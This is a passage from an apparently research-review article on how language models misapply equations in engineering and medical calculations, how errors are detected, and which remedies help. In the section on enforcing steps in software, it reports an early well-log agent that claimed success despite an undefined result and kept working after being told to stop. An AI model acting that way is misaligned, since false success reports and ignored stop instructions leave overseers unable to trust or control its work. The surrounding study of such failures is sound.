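Badave and colleagues recommend using such flags to monitor agents while they work. They suggest that an agent could be stopped when both this flag and the one for verified results are absent, though they say this needs testing on new tasks. But according to their methods section, the flags appear only at the end of a trajectory. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *AssetOpsBench-Live* that the clarity score comes from an LLM judge that also scores hallucinations. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), which reports on a competition using the same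 test, lists both scores among the grades for each run.

The judge prompt printed in *AssetOpsBench* includes the expected answer. This version asks for three other flags but not clarity, so the clarity judge may have had different information. Either way, the clarity flag doesn't exist until grading, so the AUC of 0.908 mostly shows that one grade predicts another. It is an open question whether a judge could assess clarity equally well during the work, without the expected answer.

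The choice of judge also matters. *AssetOpsBench* compared possible judges with human experts and found that GPT-4.1 matched them only 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Llama 4 Maverick was chosen because it agreed with the experts substantially more often. Patel and colleagues list the subjectivity of the judge's hallucination score as a problem for future work.

### Locating the faulty step

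A warning that a long trajectory contains an error is much more useful if it also gives the error's location. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models could locate errors without seeing the right answers. Of the 693 trajectories in the test, 443 end in a plausible but wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would lead to the right final answer. In the column calculation, this is the third step, where the model applies Euler's formula. The missing slenderness check has no step of its own, so the responsible step is the one that needed the check.

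Gemini 2.5 Pro did best under the standard prompt and found the responsible step in 41.1% of the wrong trajectories, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Its results depended heavily on the type of error. It located 64.4% of reasoning errors but only 14.6% of errors in tool use, a category that includes leaving out a required tool call. No model located more than 19.4% of the tool-use errors. (The paper's summary gives 11.6% as the best model's score on these errors, but its detailed results show that this is the average of five commercial models.)

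Longer trajectories were harder. GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3% of trajectories with up to five steps, but in 23.9% of those with 11 or more. Showing GPT-5 the trajectory one step at a time raised its overall score from 32.7% to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini's, but used more than three times as many tokens.

The test is harder than ordinary work because Liu and colleagues removed every trajectory on which four LLM judges fully agreed. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Some of the difficulty comes from the task itself, since the human annotators initially agreed on the responsible step only 77.9% of the time.

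Other detectors mark individual words instead of whole steps. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to score every token in an answer from 0 to 1, and counted a token as an error if it scored above 0.5. Scoring tokens suits free-form answers, which don't always divide neatly into steps.

On wrong answers to four sets of mathematics problems, the trained detectors scored about 60 to 69 out of 100 on token-level F1. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model at least four times their size, scored 51 to 56. The smallest detector scored below 10 before training. On correct answers, the detectors left 89% to 99% of the tokens unmarked, and the larger detectors generally marked fewer tokens wrongly.

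The reference labels came from two other models, GPT-5 and o3, so the scores measure how closely the detectors agree with them. If GPT-5 and o3 both overlooked a misapplied equation, a detector that marked it as an error would lose points.

Omitted steps are a more basic problem because a detector can mark only words that are in the answer, and the column answer has no words about slenderness.

### Human readers

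A person with relevant training can supply knowledge that is missing from the answer. Deutsch and Oca tested this with 38 engineering students, who each reviewed four of GPT-5.1's solutions to physics questions. Two solutions were right and two were wrong. The students decided whether each one was correct and rated their own confidence:

| Solution | Students who judged it correctly | Students who judged it wrongly |
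|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 36 | 2 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 34 | 4 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted wrong solutions 7.9% of the time and rejected right ones 21.1% of the time. (One sentence in the paper's results states this comparison the wrong way round, but the counts and the later discussion are clear.)

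Both wrong solutions came from questions on which GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option in most of its 100 trials. Repeating the questions would therefore have made the wrong answers look reliable, but 92% of the students' judgments of these solutions were correct. The students had taken or were taking courses in the subject, so their knowledge did not depend on the model's answer.

The results may not carry over to longer calculations. The questions were conceptual and multiple-choice, with brief explanations, and the students knew to look for mistakes. An engineer reading a ten-page analysis near a deadline has more to check and less reason to suspect any particular line. Deutsch and Oca cite an earlier study of programming answers in which readers missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases.

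Students who used AI more often tended to make more mistakes in the survey, with a correlation of −0.364 between frequency of use and the number of correct judgments. Deutsch and Oca interpret this as a weaker ability to detect hallucinations. However, in 16 of the 22 mistakes, students rejected a correct solution, so frequent users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting. The survey included only 38 students from one university and four questions, which isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

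Students' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Most reported high confidence either way, and those who rated themselves better at spotting AI errors tended to do slightly worse, although that result could be due to chance.

The high rate of false rejections would matter more in practice than it did in the survey, where half of the solutions were wrong. If a model got only 20 of 1,000 answers wrong, and its reviewers made mistakes at the same rates as these students, they would catch about 18 of the wrong answers but also reject about 207 of the 980 right ones. They would have to investigate about 11 false alarms for every real error they caught, and each investigation would require working out the right answer in some other way.

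## Preventing the errors

If reviewers have to investigate 11 false alarms for every error they catch, it is worth preventing some of the errors in the first place. Each of the main remedies works on only some of the faults:

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved equations | Equations the model doesn't know | Conditions the model doesn't check | Measured |
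| A prescribed procedure | Steps the model would skip | Equations the model doesn't know | Measured, mainly by LLM judges |
| Training on formula choice | Wrong choices in the topics it covers | Implausible results and unstated assumptions | Measured on one set of problems |
| A solver | Wrong arithmetic | Wrong equations | Measured |
| A workflow fixed in software | Skipped or misordered steps | Checks its designers left out | A proposal and a developer's experience |

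### Supplying the equation

Zheng and colleagues collected 847 equations and physical limits for heat-shield work from two textbooks and a NASA report. Each entry contains the equation, the conditions under which it holds (such as a speed above Mach 5), and a note on what goes wrong when someone misapplies it. The system uses this store in three steps:

1. It picks out the Mach number, temperature range and type of wall from the problem.
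2. It searches the store by keyword and by meaning, and ranks equations for that regime above ones that only look similar.
3. It puts the best matches in the prompt with their conditions, and instructs the model to choose among them and justify the choice against those conditions.

These are the method scores out of 100, with and without retrieval:

| Model | Without | With | Share of missing points recovered | Fall in hallucination-class errors |
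|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 90.2 | 19% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79.2 | 84.1 | 23% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8 | 83.6 | 26% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8 | 79.4 | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.2 | 57.3 | 26% | 71% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 18% | 68% |

The weaker models gained more points, mainly because they started with lower scores. The strongest and weakest models gained almost the same share of the points they had been missing.

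The hallucination class includes real equations from the wrong field, such as the groundwater law in the porous-wall problem, so part of the drop in this class comes from fewer misapplied equations. Zheng and colleagues don't report formula-selection scores with retrieval, so the size of that part is unclear. Most of the remaining errors were misread values and arithmetic mistakes.

The one-page sheet of 20 formulas raised GPT-5.2's score by 2.3 points, and the store of 847 equations did barely better, evidently because the model already had the equations it needed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the sheet added 5.0 points and the store added 7.6.

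The test also favours retrieval, because all the problems came from one of the two textbooks. An engineer with the right handbook has the same advantage, but one working on an unusual problem may not. The two columns also may not cover the same problems. Zheng and colleagues tested the remedies on a held-out part of the set, but the scores without retrieval match those for all 420 problems.

Retrieval by regime works best when the problem states the regime. A hypersonic problem usually gives the Mach number, but the column problem gives a length and a diameter, so the model has to calculate the slenderness ratio before it can tell which formula applies. It would have to do this even if the store returned both Euler's and Johnson's formulas with their limits.

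In medicine, Wang and colleagues combined formula retrieval with code that does the arithmetic. On questions that use an equation, accuracy under their step-by-step grading rose from 43.9% to 64.4% for GPT-4o and from 43.4% to 78.4% for Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the formula from that of the code.

On scoring systems, by contrast, GPT-4o got 51.0% with retrieval and code but 62.2% with a single worked example from the same calculator. Wang and colleagues suggest that the example also showed the model how to turn a patient's notes into points, which a formula can't do. Phi-4-mini, a very small model, did better with retrieval (35.1%, compared with 12.1%).

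Supplying a formula can also introduce the error it was meant to prevent. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, checked the formula texts they were giving to models for the 55 calculators in MedCalc-Bench. They found that 28 were wrong or incomplete, and 10 of those could not reproduce the reference answer. For four calculators of the "delta gap", which doctors derive from the anion gap in blood chemistry, the text gave the formula for the anion gap itself, so a model that followed it would have applied the wrong equation.

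The researchers corrected the texts and repeated the runs. They also checked the 55 formulas against the medical literature and had concerns about the version, use or coefficients of 16. Newer guidelines had replaced four. A store of equations therefore needs maintenance, and it helps only with what it contains. Similarly, documentation greatly improved CMBAgent's scores, but not on the two tasks it didn't cover.

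### Prescribing the procedure

A model that knows the right equation may still skip the check that would lead to it. Zheng and colleagues wrote a seven-step protocol for this problem and put it in the prompt:

1. Identify the flow regime and verify that it is within the range of any formula you plan to use.
2. Choose the governing equations and justify them for this regime.
3. List the given values with their units, and flag anything missing or ambiguous.
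4. Check that the units are consistent before substituting.
5. Calculate, showing intermediate results.
6. Compare the result with known physical limits and the expected order of magnitude.
7. State what the result means physically.

If the model can't complete a step, it has to say so and describe what further information it needs.

A model that followed this protocol would not make the column error. The first step requires the slenderness, and the sixth would expose a stress above the yield stress. The measured effect on the choice of equation was nevertheless tiny. These are average scores out of 2, before and after:

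| Dimension | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula selection | 1.62 → 1.64 | 1.71 → 1.73 | 1.10 → 1.14 |
| Calculation accuracy | 1.55 → 1.58 | 1.66 → 1.68 | 1.21 → 1.25 |
| Physical plausibility | 1.41 → 1.74 | 1.48 → 1.79 | 1.05 → 1.48 |
| Assumptions | 0.92 → 1.61 | 1.03 → 1.68 | 0.61 → 1.22 |
| Interpretation | 1.33 → 1.72 | 1.41 → 1.78 | 0.88 → 1.41 |

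The overall method scores rose by 7.2, 6.1 and 10.8 points. Under the rubric's weights, the last three rows accounted for 5 to 6 of those points for each model, and formula selection accounted for 0.2 to 0.4.

The prompt may have raised the grade more than it improved the work. Its steps deliberately match the first seven dimensions of the rubric, so a model that follows them writes a sentence addressing each one. The clearest sign is that the plausibility scores rose while the scores for equations, inputs and arithmetic barely moved. Values can't become more physically reasonable unless one of those three changes, so the judge probably gave credit for the written check, whatever its result. Numerical accuracy would have helped settle the question, but Zheng and colleagues don't report it for this remedy.

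Some of the improvement is still real, because readers can verify a stated assumption. Asking for a specific step can also work well, as it did when Wu and colleagues asked their agent to test its statistical assumptions. A general instruction to check the regime is weaker, because the model still has to identify the right check.

Industrial engineers have tried other prompting methods. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, compared five at Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment. They ran each method 100 times on one fixed task with GPT-5, and had the same model judge whether the result was better than the answer to a plain prompt:

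| Method | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding details to each sensor record | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A chain of agents with one task each | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| Adding a glossary of abbreviations | 77 | 22 | 1 |
| Repeating the prompt until answers agree | 75 | 18 | 7 |
| Extracting the facts first, then writing | 34 | 25 | 41 |

The fourth row is a reason to distrust the judge. In that method, the model answers the same prompt repeatedly until two consecutive answers are similar, and the judge compares the last answer with the first. Both come from the same model and prompt, so an unbiased judge should choose each about equally often. The judge chose the last answer 75 times and the first 7 times. The researchers shuffled the answers, but one of the judge's comments refers to "the Method response", so the judge may have had information about which answer was supposed to be better. Scores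 of 77 and 80 are hard to distinguish from the effect of that bias.

The top and bottom rows are more informative. The first method added each component's type, normal range, fault threshold and dependencies to the raw sensor data, much as Zheng and colleagues added conditions to equations. A human reviewer checked 20 of those comparisons and agreed with the judge, although Freeman and colleagues can't rule out that the judge favoured longer answers.

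The last method, dividing a task into smaller ones, can remove steps it is meant to protect. When the task was to plan a software project, the extraction step kept the named components but often dropped requirements such as monitoring, documentation and security. The writing step did not receive the original request, so it couldn't restore them. When the writing step also received the request as a checklist, the judge preferred the result in 8 of 10 runs.

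### Training on formula choice

Prompts can't supply knowledge that neither the model nor the store has. Training can, and it can also correct a habit. The method that Hu and colleagues used to reward consistent steps needs the model to find the right approach at least once. The extra problems on which Zheng and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead supplied the right choice directly. The researchers turned each training problem into up to three new ones, of these kinds:

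- the same situation in a neighbouring speed range, where a different formula applies
- a problem worded like one type but with conditions that call for another
- a problem whose correct answer includes a statement that the usual formula doesn't apply

Each example included an explanation of the choice. The third kind is closest to the column problem, where the correct first step is to reject Euler's formula.

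The overall method score rose from 71.8 to 81.5. About half of the gain came from the model's two weakest topics, viscous interaction and nonequilibrium flow, which make up only 70 of the 420 problems. Formula selection scores, out of 2, rose by 0.74 and 0.61 on these topics, compared with 0.12 on Newtonian theory.

The overall figure may be slightly too high. Averaging the results for each topic, weighted by its number of problems, gives a gain of 8.1 points. The same weighting reproduces the published overall gain of 0.26 in formula selection, so 8.1 is probably more accurate.

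This is much better than the protocol's 0.02 in formula selection, but the trained model still scored only about 46 out of 100 on both specialist topics. Training improved the model's handling of physical plausibility and unstated assumptions only a little, and the remaining errors were concentrated in the harder problems, which combine several areas of physics. The test problems came from the same book as the training problems, so the results don't show whether the model would choose formulas better in another branch of engineering.

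With training, retrieval and the protocol together, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 88.7. The three remedies raised its score by a total of 24.5 points when used separately but by 17.0 when combined, so they fix some of the same errors. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 91.4, above GPT-5.2's unaided 87.9. Some of that lead may come from the protocol's effect on the grade.

### Handing the arithmetic to a solver

Some equations can't be rearranged to give the unknown directly. Engineers solve them with Newton's method, which starts from a guess x and repeatedly improves it:

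new x = x − f(x)/f′(x)

In *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) tested whether language models should solve equations themselves or leave that to a program. They gave six models 100 equation-solving problems from seven fields, described in ordinary words. In one condition, the model returned a number as its answer. In the other, it returned an equation of the form f(x) = 0 and a starting guess, and a program applied Newton's method, which uses the slope of f.

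The average error fell from between 77% and 124%, depending on the model, to between 23% and 30%. Nearly all of this improvement came from 16 electronics problems, where the average error fell from 510% to 35%. On the other 84 problems, it fell only from about 28% to 24%.

The electronics result is odd. The problems ask for the voltage across a diode in a simple circuit. Kodathala and Vunnam attribute the large errors to the diode's exponential behaviour, but that behaviour keeps the voltage within a narrow range. For the circuits they describe, answering 0.7 V every time would give an error of at most about 50%. An average error of 510% suggests another cause, such as models giving the voltage across the wrong component.

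The comparison also put the unaided models at a disadvantage, because the prompt required them to return only the number. And the published solver stops when its estimate is close to the reference answer, which a real user wouldn't have.

The remaining 24% error is the most useful result for misapplied equations. Newton's method can solve equations like these to many decimal places, so most of that error must have arisen before the solver started, from a wrong equation, a misread value or a starting guess that led to the wrong solution. In thermodynamics, the solver made no difference (39% with and without it). These problems use the van der Waals equation for real gases, which can have three solutions for the volume. The models sometimes set it up wrongly or started from an impossible value.

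The column example shows why a solver can't catch a wrong equation. Suppose a model writes Euler's formula as f(P) = P − π²EI/L². The slope is 1, so Newton's method reaches 606 kN in one step from any starting guess. The second step changes nothing, and the solver reports convergence. The solution is exact for that equation, but Newton's method doesn't test whether the column is slender enough for Euler's formula to apply.

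Ocampo Osorio and colleagues measured the two parts of the job separately, using two open models on 1,100 medical calculations:

| What the model received | Arithmetic by | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula and patient's values | The model | 72.0% | 83.5% |
| Formula and patient's values | A program the model wrote | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Patient's notes only | A program the model wrote | 28.0% | 44.7% |

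Running a program raised the larger model's score by 7 points and the smaller model's by about 3, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Removing the formula and the values lowered both models' scores by more than 45 points, even though the program still did the arithmetic. The calculator test by Zheng and colleagues, which left formula selection unchanged, was consistent with these results.

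The third row removes two things at once, but another part of the study helps to separate them. The team also had hand-written code for 22 of the calculators, covering 440 cases. When the models only had to read the values from the notes and pass them to this code, both got about 97% of those cases right. When they had to recall the formula as well, they got 40% and 58%. On these cases, at least, the formula was the main difficulty. (The code also determined which values the model had to look for, and that is part of knowing the formula.)

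With the correct values, the hand-written code was right in all 440 cases it answered and returned no answer for the other 660. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues recommend using verified code where it exists, a generated program where it doesn't, and giving no answer where neither is trustworthy. Using verified code first and generated programs for the rest, they reached 81.6% with the smaller model and 91.1% with the larger one, given the formulas and values. Many of the remaining errors were unnecessary unit conversions and scores read from the wrong row of a table.

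### The cost of calling tools

Tools can also make a model worse at a task it could do alone. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, gave three models school word problems, most with distracting sentences added, and a calculator. They measured accuracy in four conditions, each adding one part of the process:

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
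| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-call format, but no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| A tool that returns nothing useful | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| A working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

The differences between rows add up to the total effect. For GPT-4.1-mini, the format lowered the score by 4.0 points, the process of calling tools lowered it by 37.9, and the working calculator raised it by 27.8, for a net loss of 14.1 points. Zhang and colleagues call this penalty the "tool-use tax".

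The size of the middle figure depends on the dummy tool. A model that waits for a result and gets nothing useful may fail for that reason, so the third row probably exaggerates both the accuracy lost by calling tools and the later gain from the calculator. The net loss doesn't depend on the dummy tool. The distracting sentences don't explain the loss either, because on the unaltered problems GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% without the calculator and 75.4% with it.

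The calculator helped little on problems this easy. When the models solved a problem with a working calculator but not with the dummy tool, they could also solve it by reasoning alone 90–95% of the time. On questions that required finding facts in several passages, the net loss was only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

In most of the failures with the calculator, the model stopped before doing all the required calculations. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to decide, when the model was about to answer, whether it should take another step. The classifier and a prompt to review each calculation together raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 74.9% on a held-out set, still below its score without tools. For GPT-4.1-mini, they recovered only about 5% of the loss.

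All three models are small or old, and newer models have had far more training with tools, so the losses are probably much smaller now. The results still suggest giving an agent a solver for equations that need one, but not for arithmetic it can already do reliably.

### Enforcing the steps in software

With the remedies so far, the model can still skip a step. Ajibade's *Designing Agentic AI Systems for Subsurface Workflows* describes an agent that interprets well logs, which are measurements taken along a borehole to find oil and gas. One important result is water saturation, the share of the rock's pore space that contains water. Calculating it requires porosity, and a good porosity estimate may need a correction for shale.

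The first version relied on instructions in the prompt. Sometimes the agent calculated water saturation before it had the porosity. The formula then returned "not a number", meaning an undefined result, but the agent still reported success. It also repeated finished calculations and kept working after being told to stop.

Ajibade moved these rules into ordinary code. The agent can still propose the next step, but the program runs it only if the required inputs exist and pass validation. The program also stores each result for later steps. The agent can no longer choose equations freely, because that "proved unreliable" and led to inconsistent assumptions and circular reasoning. Ajibade reports that the new version is more predictable and efficient, but this is based on a developer's experience, with no error rates given.

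This design prevents a calculation from running without a porosity value, but that value could still come from a formula that is wrong for the rock unless the validation checks that the formula applies.

Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, proposes stricter control for a field that estimates how likely people are to make mistakes, for example in the control room of a nuclear power plant. The analysis follows an official method with defined stages. Hildebrandt would write each stage as a contract that specifies:

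- the inputs that must exist before the step can start
- the sources the agent may use
- the output, as a table or record with fixed fields instead of free text
- the status of each claim, such as "unsupported" or "analyst judgement required"
- rules that no output may break, such as drawing no conclusion about a particular plant from general guidance
- the conditions that stop the work, and the human review that lets it continue

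In one example, an agent assesses how well operators would diagnose a steam generator leak from their instruments. It needs the plant's own procedure to do this. If the procedure is missing, the agent must record the missing source and stop the analysis, rather than substitute what operators usually do. The omission then appears as an empty field, which is much easier to notice than a missing sentence in a fluent report.

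This is a proposal with an invented example and no measurements, and Hildebrandt says more research is needed to find out whether it reduces errors. Software can confirm that the evidence field is filled in, but not that the evidence is good enough, and people may trust a completed form more than they should.

For the column, a field labelled "slenderness checked" would do little to prevent the error, because the model could enter "yes" without calculating anything. In a stronger design, the software would calculate the slenderness of 80 from the length and diameter, compare it with the limit of 126, and block the use of Euler's formula. The model could not skip this check, but the software's designer would have to know that Euler's formula needs it. The workflow from Jeon and colleagues also has fixed stages, but none includes this check.
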